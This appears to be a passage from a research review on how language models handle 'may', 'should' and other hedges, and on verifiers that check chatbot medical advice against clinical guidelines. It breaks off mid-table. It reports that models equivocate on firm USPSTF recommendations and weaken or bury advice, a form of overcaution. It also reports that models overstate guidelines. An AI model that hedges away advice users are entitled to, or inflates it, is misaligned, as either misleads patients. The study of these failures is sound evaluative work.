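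### Obligation and permission in the 2025 benchmark

*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed test of the inferences behind the two-way check. It uses 640 problems covering 11 patterns of deontic reasoning and 480 covering 8 matching epistemic patterns. Each problem gave a premise and a hypothesis, and the model had to answer "entailment" or "non-entailment". Some sentences agreed with common sense, some contradicted it, and some used nonsense words.

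The table shows the percentage of correct answers for nine deontic patterns when the models received only an instruction and the problem.

| Inference | Expected answer | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory, so permitted | Follows | 57 | 38 | 82 | 38 | 68 |
| Not permitted, so not obligatory | Follows | 100 | 82 | 100 | 87 | 93 |
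| Not obligatory, so permitted not to | Follows | 97 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 93 |
| Permitted not to, so not obligatory | Follows | 100 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 77 |
| Not permitted, so obligatory not to | Follows | 72 | 77 | 85 | 93 | 67 |
| Permitted, so obligatory | Does not follow | 100 | 100 | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Not obligatory, so not permitted | Does not follow | 100 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 100 |
| Permitted not to, so obligatory not to | Does not follow | 100 | 100 | 70 | 47 | 67 |
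| Obligatory, so obligatory to do this or something else | Does not follow | 40 | 50 | 10 | 53 | 68 |

The expected answer in the last row follows ordinary judgement, not standard deontic logic. This table omits the other two patterns, which concern permission to do one thing or another, because the paper's text and its results table report conflicting model results for them.

Four of the five models never inferred obligation from permission, which suggests they could help detect overstatement, at least in short, clear sentences. The models did much worse at inferring permission from obligation, although that step is equally basic.

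Part of the trouble comes from the test's wording. The benchmark expresses permission in five ways: "permissible", "acceptable", "permitted", "allowed" and "can choose to". In one problem, the task is to decide whether "You can choose to take care of your health" follows from "You must take care of your health". GPT-4o answered no, on the grounds that having a choice makes something optional. Most English speakers would probably agree, so counting this answer as an error seems harsh.

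If the problems are spread evenly over the five phrases, 20% of them contain "can choose to", and a model that failed only on those would score 80%. After seeing one worked example of each pattern, GPT-4o scored 82%, GPT-4o-mini 85%, Llama-3.3-70B 80% and Phi-4 92%, so the phrase might account for most of their remaining errors. Without examples, GPT-4o failed 43% of the problems and GPT-4o-mini 62%, which is too many for the phrase to explain.

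Implicature is a plausible explanation for the rest. "Permitted" suggests "not obligatory", which may be why GPT-4o so often failed to infer "permitted" from "obligatory". It got every problem right on the logically equivalent inference from "not permitted" to "not obligatory", where that suggestion doesn't arise. Ozeki and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, though GPT-4o's written reasoning about "can choose to" fits it.

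These figures give a rough estimate of how GPT-4o would perform in the two-way test. When a guideline permits something that the answer makes obligatory, GPT-4o would correctly reject the forward direction every time but accept the reverse only 57% of the time. It would therefore label 57% of these overstatements correctly and the other 43% as "different content, or conflict". The split would be the same for understatements. GPT-4o would still flag all of these pairs as mismatches, though often with the wrong explanation. Worked examples would raise the share with the right explanation to 82%.

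A one-way test with the same model would catch every overstatement. It would also catch 43% of the understatements, because the model misreads "permitted". These figures assume that guidelines and answers are as tidy as the benchmark's sentences. The benchmark also compares only obligation and permission, which are further apart in strength than "we recommend" and "we suggest".

Negation caused errors that medical users would notice. Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-4 accepted about a third of the inferences from "allowed not to" to "must not". A verifier with that weakness could accept "You must not take aspirin" as a faithful report of "You may decide against aspirin". GPT-4o made no such mistakes, but it missed 28% of the inferences from "not permitted" to "obligatory not to", and 68% when asked to reason step by step.

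Agreement with common sense also affected accuracy. Across the deontic problems, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time on sentences that agreed with common sense and 72% on those that contradicted it. Phi-4 showed the opposite pattern, with 76% on sentences that agreed and 88% on those that didn't. Guidelines sometimes reverse familiar advice, as they did with aspirin for healthy older people, so developers should include such reversals when they test a verifier.

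Ozeki and colleagues also tested rules that apply only to certain people, and the models struggled when a problem said that someone fell outside the rule. For example, if a guideline says that adults at high cardiovascular risk should take a statin, it doesn't follow that a patient who is not at high risk needs no statin, because another recommendation might cover him, perhaps one for people with diabetes. Long documents make such judgements harder. In Dou, Brena and colleagues' *DeonticBench* (2026), which asks models to apply legal and policy rules to particular cases, the best score on the hard tax-law subset was 44.4%.

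### What newer reasoning models do with "may"

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, might handle these inferences better. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared four open reasoning models with three ordinary open models. Its 200 problems included 20 that tested the implicature of "may", such as whether "You may also not take the train" follows from "You may take the train".

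The reasoning models accepted this inference in 16% of cases. The other models accepted it in 38% when they reasoned step by step and in 53% when they answered directly, though individual models varied widely. The reasoning models' answers therefore fit the literal meaning of "may" more often, as the two-way test requires. The study did not test the step from obligation to permission, so it is only a guess that they would also do better there.

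Reading literally, the reasoning models rejected Ross's inference, from "you should do A" to "you should do A or B", in only 12.5% of cases. A one-way verifier built on them would probably pass "You should take warfarin or aspirin" when the guideline recommended only warfarin.

Prompts move models towards formal logic more reliably than towards everyday judgement. When prompted to use strict formal logic, six of the seven models followed logic in at least 92% of the problems where the two disagree. When prompted to use everyday interpretation, gpt-oss-120b still split almost evenly between them. Developers can therefore get the literal reading fairly reliably, but they shouldn't count on a prompt to make a model interpret advice as a patient would. Ozeki and colleagues took the everyday answers from established examples in linguistics and philosophy, and leave open how far ordinary people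 would agree with each one.

A verifier may also need to follow a publisher's definition of a word rather than the familiar one. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) tested something similar in formal logic, using pairs of problems with identical premises and conclusions but different rules about possible worlds, which changed the correct answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 4.4% when it answered directly and 88.1% on the same prompts with its reasoning mode on. If this carries over to publishers' definitions, a developer who adds them to the prompt should also let the model reason before it answers.

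### Hedges about the evidence

The same logic applies to certainty. "Aspirin prevents heart attacks" entails "Aspirin may prevent heart attacks", but not the reverse. In the 2025 benchmark, GPT-4o accepted 92% of inferences from certainty to possibility and none from possibility to certainty. A one-way test would therefore usually pass an answer that presents a well-established effect as only possible.

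More finely graded hedges are harder. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, gave 29 models 14,320 short questions about "must", "probably" and "might". For instance, if Savir is probably going to be at the party, is it true that he might be there? To expose models that simply favour one answer, the researchers took the lower of two scores:

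competence floor = min(accuracy when "yes" is correct, accuracy when "no" is correct).

On this measure, a model that always says "yes" scores zero, even if most of the correct answers are "yes". Only 9 of the 29 models did better than chance. Rewording the negation in a question, for example from "not correct" to "incorrect", changed accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

The two-way test would fail if the model were biased towards one answer, because a bias towards "yes" would make it label nearly everything a match and a bias towards "no" would make it find conflicts everywhere. Developers can detect this by testing the verifier on equal numbers of matches, overstatements, understatements and conflicts, and reporting its accuracy on each separately. Hasan and colleagues mostly tested models with openly available weights, so the strongest commercial models may be less biased.

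Few studies seem to test whether entailment models or LLM judges notice a changed hedge in medical text. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025), for example, covers the preliminary step of identifying hedges. It describes a prompt that asks Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract only the words that express uncertainty about one named finding, and lists the 42 most common phrases. Linking each hedge to a finding makes clear what the hedge applies to, which matters because a report can express certainty about one abnormality and doubt about another. The paper does not show whether a model would flag a summary that dropped the hedge.

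Text similarity is a poor substitute for entailment when checking how strongly a claim is worded. Many systems find relevant passages by converting sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measuring how close they are. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports how close variations on "Alice's clearance is admin" were to the original, where a score of 1 means the two embeddings point in the same direction. A version with "might" scored 0.92, slightly higher than an equally confident paraphrase at 0.90, and an explicit denial scored 0.78. "Aspirin might prevent heart attacks" could therefore score as a close match for "aspirin prevents heart attacks".

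However, the embeddings still encoded the hedge, since a simple classifier trained on them separated the hedged sentences from the confident ones without error. Similarity can therefore help a verifier find the right recommendation, but the verifier also needs a separate check on the hedge, which would have to be trained and tested on medical sentences.

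## Detecting advice that is stronger than the guideline

The tests of entailment models described so far used short, tidy sentences. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for overstatement in full answers to clinical questions. They had 14 language models answer from guideline text and quote the passage behind each claim, then used an LLM judge to compare the claims with the quotes. The judge labeled about 4% of the claims as stronger or more certain than their quotes. However, the study's human check did not cover that label, and two other judges applied it less often.

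### Fourteen models and four guidelines

The system drew on four American guidelines: the 2019 ACC/AHA guideline that contains the aspirin recommendation, and newer ones on blood pressure (2025), cholesterol (2026) and diabetes (2026). Zhang and colleagues selected 74 subsections and had GPT-4o-mini write three questions about each, 222 in all. In each set, one question was factual, one described a patient, and one was about how to discuss the topic with a patient.

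For each question, a language model picked the relevant guideline sections, and all 14 models received the same text. They had to answer in two or three short sentences, using only those sections, and attach a short word-for-word quote to every clinical claim. A program checked that each quote appeared in the cited section. The models made 8,033 claims, of which 7,049 had at least one genuine quote and went to the judge. Most of the other 984 came from three small models that often omitted or altered quotes. A "claim" here is a whole sentence, so it can contain several of the atomic claims described earlier.

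These conditions favoured the models, because they were usually given the right guideline section. A chatbot that answers without the guideline text might overstate its advice more often. But the limit of two or three sentences may have made the models more likely to drop hedges and conditions.

### The order of the judge's questions

The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, received only the question, the claim and its quotes. Its instructions were to use the question as context but not as evidence. For example, if the question describes a man with diabetes, the claim "he should take a statin" doesn't have to repeat that he has diabetes.

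The judge first decided whether the quotes fully supported the claim, partly supported it, did not support it or contradicted it. If a claim fell short without contradicting its quotes, the judge chose one label, in this order:

1. If the quote does not make the claim's point at all, the label is "unsupported addition".
2. If the quote reports an association and the claim states a cause, it is "causal upgrade".
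3. If the quote names a narrower group of patients and the claim loosens or drops that condition, it is "scope inflation".
4. If the claim raises the strength or certainty of the point, for example from "may consider" to "should", it is "strength inflation".

When a claim both overstated one point and added another, the overstatement took priority.

As an invented example, suppose a guideline says that a drug "may be reasonable for adults with type 2 diabetes" and "is associated with slower kidney decline". The rules would give these labels:

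| Sentence in the answer | What changed | Label |
|---|---|---|
| "Adults with type 2 diabetes should take the drug." | "May be reasonable" became "should" | Strength inflation |
| "The drug may be reasonable for adults." | The advice now covers adults without diabetes | Scope inflation |
| "The drug slows kidney decline." | An association became a cause | Causal upgrade |
| "The drug may be reasonable for adults with type 2 diabetes and works best at night." | The timing is new | Unsupported addition |
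| "All adults should take the drug." | Both the population and the verb changed | Scope inflation |

The last sentence is the worst of the five, but its label reveals only one of its two errors.

"Strength inflation" covers both the strength of the recommendation and the certainty of the evidence, so a change from "may consider" to "should" gets the same label as one from "may reduce" to "reduces". Zhang and colleagues' counts don't separate the two. There is also no label for advice that is too weak, and a one-way comparison like this one tends to accept such advice.

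### How often the models overstated their quotes

The table shows how many claims received the strength inflation label. The percentages are based on the main judge's counts, and the last two columns give the counts from two alternative judges.

| Model | Claims judged | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (main judge) | Share | GPT-5-mini as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 195 | 15 | 7.7% | 7 | 6 |
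| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 580 | 37 | 6.4% | 47 | 48 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 645 | 40 | 6.2% | 22 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 33 | 5.4% | 33 | 35 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 348 | 18 | 5.2% | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 647 | 29 | 4.5% | 17 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | 653 | 26 | 4.0% | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 511 | 20 | 3.9% | 13 | 17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 563 | 18 | 3.2% | 10 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 207 | 6 | 2.9% | 4 | 3 |
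| Claude Sonnet 5 | 621 | 17 | 2.7% | 9 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 527 | 14 | 2.7% | 5 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 522 | 13 | 2.5% | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 418 | 7 | 1.7% | 2 | 8 |
| All models | 7,049 | 293 | 4.2% | 196 | 216 |

The main judge also found 115 cases of scope inflation (1.6%) and 12 causal upgrades (0.2%). It found unsupported additions in far more claims (2,725, or 39%).

Most of those additions seem to come from poor quoting rather than invention. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be counselled about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but the passage it quoted did not include when to start. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections for the missing support, and it found some for 94% of the partly supported claims with additions.

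The 4.2% probably understates how often recommendations become too strong, because many claims contain no recommendation and only report a fact, such as how much a statin lowers cholesterol. The share of answers with an inflated claim can also be higher than the share of claims that are inflated. If Claude Opus 5's 40 inflated claims were all in different answers, 18% of its 222 answers would contain one.

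### How far to trust the counts

Two of the paper's authors checked the main judge by sorting 70 pairs of claims and quotes as fully supported, partly supported, or neither, without seeing the judge's labels. Their agreement with the judge was high, with Cohen's kappas of 0.86 and 0.81. (Kappa corrects for chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.) The two authors agreed with each other about as closely, at 0.85.

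They did not label the type of shortfall, so the check shows that the judge can detect when a quote falls short, but not that it can distinguish a stronger verb from a wider population or a new fact. The sample of 70 was too small to test this anyway. Only about 10% of the claims that the judge called partly supported had the strength label, so only about three of the 30 partly supported claims in the sample would have had it.

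The alternative judges give more reason for caution. They found 22 and 20 cases of strength inflation for Claude Opus 5, compared with the main judge's 40, so GPT-5-mini did not apply the label to at least 18 of those 40. For the two Gemini models combined, the alternative judges found more cases than the main judge, 80 and 83 compared with 70, or 6% to 7% of the models' claims across the three judges. For the other 12 models combined, they found 116 and 133 cases, compared with the main judge's 223, so the combined rate is between 2% and 4%, depending on the judge.

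Comparisons between models are even less reliable. With the main judge, Claude Opus 5's rate was almost twice GPT-5-mini's (6.2% against 3.2%), but with Grok 4.3 as judge the rates were 3.1% and 2.8%. Judges with similar totals may also have flagged different claims, and the published agreement figures can't rule this out because they cover only the support verdict. All three judges ran with reasoning turned off or set low, and more reasoning might have helped them interpret words such as "may".

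The fixed order of labels can also hide strength errors, but at most 127 of them. Even if all the claims labelled as scope inflation or causal upgrades were also stronger than the guideline, the total number of strength errors would rise from 293 to 420, or 6.0% of claims.

Some of the claims labeled as unsupported additions could also be overstatements. Under the rules, a claim that is both counts as an overstatement, but only if the judge detects the overstatement. The judge's first question refers to "the point" of the claim, as if there were only one, and more than half of Claude Opus 5's claims were at least 35 words long. In a sentence with four points, the judge could find a new detail and miss a stronger verb. If that happened in 5% of the additions, the judge would have missed another 136 overstatements.

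Short quotes cause a different problem because they can omit the strength of the recommendation. A quote can reproduce the recommendation's sentence exactly and still leave out the grade printed beside it, and a shorter quote can leave out the verb too. Suppose an answer tells a 55-year-old to take aspirin and quotes only the drug and the dose. The quote doesn't show how strongly the panel recommended aspirin, so the judge would probably label the advice an unsupported addition instead of strength inflation.

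Claims about the grade itself may not reach the judge if the model attaches no quote to them. In one answer, Claude Haiku 4.5 described a blood pressure target as "a Class I recommendation" without attaching a quote, though a strength check should test a statement like that.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models for quotes that supported *every* point in a claim. The quotes became 27% longer, and the share of judged claims with full support rose by 11 percentage points on average. The researchers did not report whether strength inflation became less common. A verifier can compare each claim with the stored record of the recommendation, so that it doesn't rely on the model's choice of quote.

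### Why each kind of overstatement needs its own label

The single label "overstatement" is too broad for these errors because they distort different parts of a recommendation. A verifier needs different information to catch each one.

A raised verb makes the advice firmer, and the verifier needs the panel's grade to catch it.

An AI answer can widen the population a recommendation applies to without changing its verb. "Aspirin might be considered for adults" keeps the Class 2b wording, so a check that looks only at strength would pass it. But the sentence also mildly recommends aspirin to 75-year-olds, for whom the panel advises against routine use. The verifier needs to know which population the recommendation covers to catch this error.

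An AI can turn an association into a causal claim without changing the advice, because "the drug is associated with fewer strokes" and "the drug prevents strokes" can both accompany the same recommendation. To catch this, the verifier needs the guideline's wording about the evidence. Human reviewers may also need training to label it consistently, since many of the doctors and students in Griebenow and colleagues' survey missed the difference between association and causation.

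Changing "the drug may prevent strokes" to "the drug prevents strokes" makes the evidence sound more certain. This is a separate error from turning an association into a cause or making the advice firmer.

The labels can also help developers find the cause of an error. If answers keep omitting "with type 2 diabetes", the software may have dropped that phrase when it split the guideline into passages. If "may be reasonable" keeps turning into "should", developers should look at how the chatbot words its advice.

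A judge could give the same advice more than one label by answering a separate question about each type of error. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) uses this kind of checklist for summaries, with six questions on certainty. Three of them are whether the summary omits hedges such as "may" or "suggests", whether it presents a tentative claim as definite, and whether it presents a hypothesis as an established fact. These questions overlap, so one missing "may" could count as three errors. For guideline advice, using one question each for the recommendation's strength, the certainty of the evidence, the population and causation would reduce the double counting. "All adults should take the drug" would then get two flags, one for "should" and one for "all adults".

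### Earlier work on health press releases

Research on exaggerated health claims began with text written by people. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they announced and with 668 news stories. It rated three kinds of exaggeration on separate scales.

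| Kind of exaggeration | Range of the scale | Press releases analysed | Exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | From no advice to explicit advice to the reader | 213 | 40% |
| Causal claims from correlations | From no relationship to an unconditional cause | 182 | 33% |
| Applying non-human research to people | From explicitly non-human to explicitly human | 105 | 36% |

The scale for advice measured how directly a text advised its readers, so the 40% is not a rate of strength inflation. "You may want to consider aspirin" would get the top rating because it addresses the reader, while "hospitals must screen every newborn" would rank one level lower despite its stronger wording. The scale for non-human research measured something closer to scope inflation, except that findings are extended from mice or cells rather than from a narrower group of patients.

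In one observational study, 58% of news stories exaggerated the advice when the press release did, compared with 17% when it did not. This design can't show how much of the exaggeration journalists copied from the press releases. A chatbot that retrieves a news story instead of the guideline could report the story faithfully and still overstate the recommendation. A verifier that compared the answer only with the retrieved story would miss the overstatement.

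In *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (2019), Bratton, Adams and colleagues repeated the analysis with press releases from 2014 and 2015, again treating the three kinds of exaggeration separately. The same team later published *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020). In that title, "following" means "after", so reading it as "because of" would add a causal claim.

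*Semi-Supervised Exaggeration Detection of Health Science Press Releases* (Wright and Augenstein, 2021) turned the ratings from the 2014 and 2019 studies into a test for software. The test contains 663 pairs of sentences, with one sentence giving the main finding from a paper's abstract and the other giving it from the press release. The ratings used four levels: no relationship, correlation, conditional cause ("might cause") and cause. The press release exaggerated the finding in 144 pairs, downplayed it in 113 and matched it in 406.

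Wright and Augenstein compared two methods. In the first, a model compared both sentences and classified whether the press release exaggerated. In the second, the model rated the strength of each sentence separately, and a program compared the ratings. With about 200 labelled sentences for the main task, the best version of the first method had a macro-F1 score of 47, while the second method scored 57. Training on 4,500 sentences raised the second method's score to 61.

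This result gives some support to recording a guideline's strength and an answer's strength separately before comparing them. However, the test favoured that method because its answer key was also made by comparing strength levels. A program could also misjudge both levels and still get the direction of the difference right.

The hardest pairs for the models included those with a direct causal claim and a conditional one, such as "causes" and "might cause", which differ by a single hedge. The models were small by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how well today's LLM judges would do. Wright and Augenstein also used only the ratings of causal claims, not the ratings of advice.

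Even a four-level scale can change meaning when other researchers reuse it. Wright and Augenstein's lowest level is for text stating that there is *no relationship*. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022), which reuses their model, describes this level as text that *does not state* a relationship.

### Overgeneralised summaries of research

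Language models also broaden claims when they summarise medical research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did any of the following:

- used a generic statement, such as "parental warmth is protective", without saying how many people it applied to
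- used the present tense, which extends a result beyond the people in the study
- recommended an action

Of the 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 had a generalised conclusion. The table shows what percentage of the summaries of those abstracts had one, for the six models tested with all three prompts. The "step by step" prompt asked the model to work systematically, and the "accuracy" prompt told it not to introduce inaccuracies.

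| Model | Simple prompt | "Step by step" prompt | "Accuracy" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion across the study, and made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, but they did not test this. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%.

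Three of the systems (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) also summarised the full articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in their summaries as in *NEJM Journal Watch*'s summaries of the same articles. Specialists wrote the *Journal Watch* summaries for other specialists, so journalists or press officers might have done less well in the comparison.

These high rates don't mean that models usually turn findings into advice. With the two longer prompts, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 800 summaries of abstracts. They turned a description into a recommendation in 21 summaries and a recommendation into a description in 28. They introduced a generic statement in 150 and removed one from 40. The summaries' main problem was being less specific about whom or what a result applied to, which is closer to scope inflation than to strength inflation. The tense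 category matters less for guidelines, which already give advice in the present tense.

One summary by Llama 3.3 70B combined these errors. The abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain treatments or none. The model called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. This omits the doses and the 26 weeks, and adds a safety claim that is not in the quoted conclusion. It also turns a trial result into something close to a recommendation.

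The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, but work from 2026 describes related problems. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how lay readers, scientists and two language models interpret generic statements. It suggests that models may write overly broad summaries because they take generics to cover more people than the writers intended. An LLM judge might also read generics too broadly. If it reads "statins reduce strokes" as applying to everyone, it could miss that an answer covers a wider population than the guideline does.

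Certainty can also increase each time a model rewrites a text. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), most of the models tested tended to inflate certainty. For example, Qwen3 8B, a small open model, paraphrased a hedged radiology finding as a definite one. With scientific texts, most of the change came in the first rewrite, but with medical texts it accumulated over repeated rewrites. A chatbot may use one model to summarise a guideline, another to draft the answer and a third to simplify it for the patient. A verifier that compares each version only with the one before could miss a series of small changes, so it should compare the final answer with the original recommendation.

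## Detecting advice that is weaker than the guideline

The USPSTF recommends testing all pregnant women for syphilis (grade A). Suppose a chatbot tells a pregnant woman only that she "may want to ask about" the test. A verifier that checks only whether the guideline supports the answer will pass this sentence. The judge that Zhang and colleagues used to measure overstatement had no label for advice that is weaker than the guideline.

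A pregnant woman who feels well and thinks the syphilis test is optional might skip it. But syphilis often causes no symptoms in the mother, and it can pass to the fetus and cause stillbirth or the death of the newborn. Prompt treatment with penicillin greatly reduces that risk. Harm from a skipped test is plausible but unproven here, because the chatbot studies discussed examined the answers, not what patients did after reading them.

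### How an answer can weaken a recommendation

A weaker verb is only one way to understate advice. These invented answers all respond to a pregnant woman who asks which tests she needs.

| Answer | How it weakens the recommendation | Would a check for unsupported claims catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| "You may want to ask about a syphilis test." | Uses a weaker verb | No, the guideline supports it |
| "Whether to have a syphilis test depends on your own goals." | Presents firm advice as a matter of preference | Perhaps, as an unsupported addition |
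| "You need a blood count and a blood group test." | Leaves the syphilis test out | No, it makes no claim about syphilis |
| A long page on diet and exercise with one line saying "You should have a syphilis test." | Buries the advice | No, the line is correct |

To catch an omitted recommendation, the verifier has to start from the guideline, find the recommendations that apply to the user's question, and check whether the answer conveys each one. It also has to read the whole answer to catch advice that is included but buried. *MedRedFlag* (2026), which tests how models handle false assumptions in patients' questions, describes physicians' review of ten answers in which GPT-5 addressed the assumption. In three of them, addressing it took up 5% of the text or less, and the physicians found that the rest of an answer often "drowned out" the correction.

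Answers can lose important content without containing any errors. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 4,320 versions of 60 low-risk health questions. An LLM judge scored how much each answer omitted or weakened, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), and the models averaged between 2.2 and 2.9. Yet two medically trained authors checked 230 answers for accuracy and gave every one the best possible score. Answers left out more when the question's wording suggested that the user knew little about health. The judge's scores matched human scores exactly 82% of the time and never differed by more than one point. The scale is therefore useful for finding incomplete answers, but it can't measure recommendation strength by itself because it combines omission with weakening.

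Whether an answer mentions a treatment can also depend on who asks. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models the same mental health cases, with each case described by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. One case concerned binge-eating disorder, for which lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. When users asked only what the model would recommend, 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to caregivers and 18% of answers to patients included the drug. When patients asked specifically about medication, 79% of answers included it.

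These figures show that a developer who tests a chatbot only with clinicians' questions could miss omissions that affect patients. They don't prove understatement, because approval is not the same as a strong recommendation and a model could reasonably suggest therapy to a patient first.

### Testing models on every USPSTF recommendation

*Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) tested 35 models on all 142 recommendations that were on the USPSTF website in May 2025. It tested 28 models in 2025 and 10 in 2026, including three in both years.

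GPT-4o wrote a question for each recommendation from the point of view of someone it applied to. For example, a 70-year-old man who had smoked asked whether he should be screened for an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. In the baseline prompt, the simulated user also said he wanted only "non-binding, hypothetical advice" and would make his own decision.

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, then judged twice whether each answer matched the USPSTF recommendation. The main results exclude answers on which the two judgments differed (220 of 3,976 in 2025 and 45 of 1,420 in 2026).

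In 2025, 55.1% of answers matched. The best model, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 66.9%, and the worst, Llama 3.3 70B, scored 45.2%. In 2026, 67.7% of answers matched, and scores ranged from 50.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 87.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. Scores hardly changed for the three models tested in both years (GPT-4.1 went from 59.4% to 60.4%), so the improvement came from newer models.

The match rate also depended on the USPSTF grade.

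| Grade | Recommendations | Match rate, 2025 | Match rate, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (recommends) | 14 | 84.8% | 93.3% |
| B (recommends) | 40 | 72.9% | 83.9% |
| C (offer selectively) | 8 | 91.8% | 94.9% |
| D (recommends against) | 22 | 61.7% | 82.7% |
| I (insufficient evidence) | 58 | 28.3% | 40.7% |

Models scored highest on grade C recommendations, where doctors are meant to use their judgement and consider what the patient wants. Johnson and Gaissmaier attribute this to models writing this way about almost everything. An answer that lists pros and cons and then refers the user to a doctor sounds like grade C whatever the panel said, so a chatbot that hedged every answer would do very well on the eight grade C recommendations.

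Grade I lowers the overall score a lot because it covers 41% of the recommendations. Without it, the match rates would be roughly 74% in 2025 and 86% in 2026. A mismatch on grade I isn't an understatement, because the panel gave no advice that an answer could weaken. The grades that matter here are A, B and D, where a mismatch could mean that the answer was too weak or reversed the advice.

Results also varied by topic and age group. In 2026, 83.2% of answers about cancer matched, but only 36.5% of answers about recommendations for children did.

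### One answer, two verdicts

An answer could count as a "match" and still be less firm than the panel's recommendation. In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini sorted the answers and the USPSTF recommendations into four categories: recommending the service, recommending against it, equivocating or encouraging the user to seek more information or a consultation, and saying there is too little evidence. It put 98% of answers in the equivocating category in 2025 and 84.7% in 2026.

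Some of those answers had counted as matches. In one case, a simulated pregnant user asked about counselling to support breastfeeding, which the USPSTF recommends (grade B). Claude 3.7 Sonnet described the benefits of counselling but called the decision "personal", wrote that it might depend on the user's goals and available time, and suggested talking to a healthcare provider. GPT-4.1-mini labelled this answer a match when it had only two options, because the answer broadly favoured counselling, and equivocating when it had four. Both labels are reasonable, but only the second shows that the answer leaves out the USPSTF's recommendation.

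Claude Opus 4.8 began its answer to the question about syphilis screening in pregnancy with "Yes", cited the grade A recommendation and gave the usual timing of the test. It also called the topic "worth discussing with your obstetric provider", but GPT-4.1-mini still classed the answer as recommending the test. This referral followed a clear recommendation and was mostly about how to carry it out, while the referral in the breastfeeding answer left the decision open.

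Some equivocation was appropriate, since 66 of the 142 recommendations were grade C or I. But even if every answer about those 66 had equivocated, at least 96% of the answers about grades A, B and D would also have done so in 2025, and at least 70% in 2026. (These minimums, like the original percentages, leave out answers that GPT-4.1-mini classified differently the second time.)

These figures depend on a broad definition of equivocation. An answer that says "you should have this test, so book it with your doctor" could count as encouraging a consultation, although it is firm. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), by contrast, counts a statement as a medical disclaimer only if the model says that it isn't a medical professional or isn't qualified to give medical advice, so "consult your physician" does not count. Flathers and colleagues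 recorded the two separately, and found advice to consult a professional in 85% of answers but a disclaimer in only 11%. Rates of "caution" are therefore comparable across studies only if the definitions match.

Johnson and Gaissmaier report Cohen's kappas of 0.89 and 0.94 for the match verdicts and 0.96 and 0.91 for the four categories. These high values show that GPT-4.1-mini produced consistent labels across two runs with the same instructions. If it mislabelled every referral as equivocation in both runs, the kappa would still be high, so only a comparison with human raters could show whether the labels are correct.

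Such a comparison might be unreliable. In the study by Flathers and colleagues, human coders agreed closely on whether an answer advised against a treatment, but much less on whether it recommended consulting a professional. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement like kappa, was 0.84 for the first question and 0.39 for the second. The study's LLM judge also found a recommendation to consult a professional in 85% of the test answers, while the human coders found one in 74%. If people can't agree on what counts as a referral, "equivocating or encouraging a consultation" is a poor basis for a verifier's verdict.

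### How the question changes the hedging

The baseline prompt may have invited hedging by asking for "non-binding, hypothetical advice". In 2026, Johnson and Gaissmaier also tried five other prompts:

- the question alone, without the request for hypothetical advice
- a follow-up that showed the model its first answer and asked it to clarify or be more definitive
- a few-shot prompt, which included examples
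- a role-based prompt, which gave the model a persona
- a chain-of-thought prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning

In this table, the match rates for all ten models combine the results for the individual models.

| Prompt | Match rate, all models | Match rate, best model | Equivocating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.7% | 87.8% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 84.7% |
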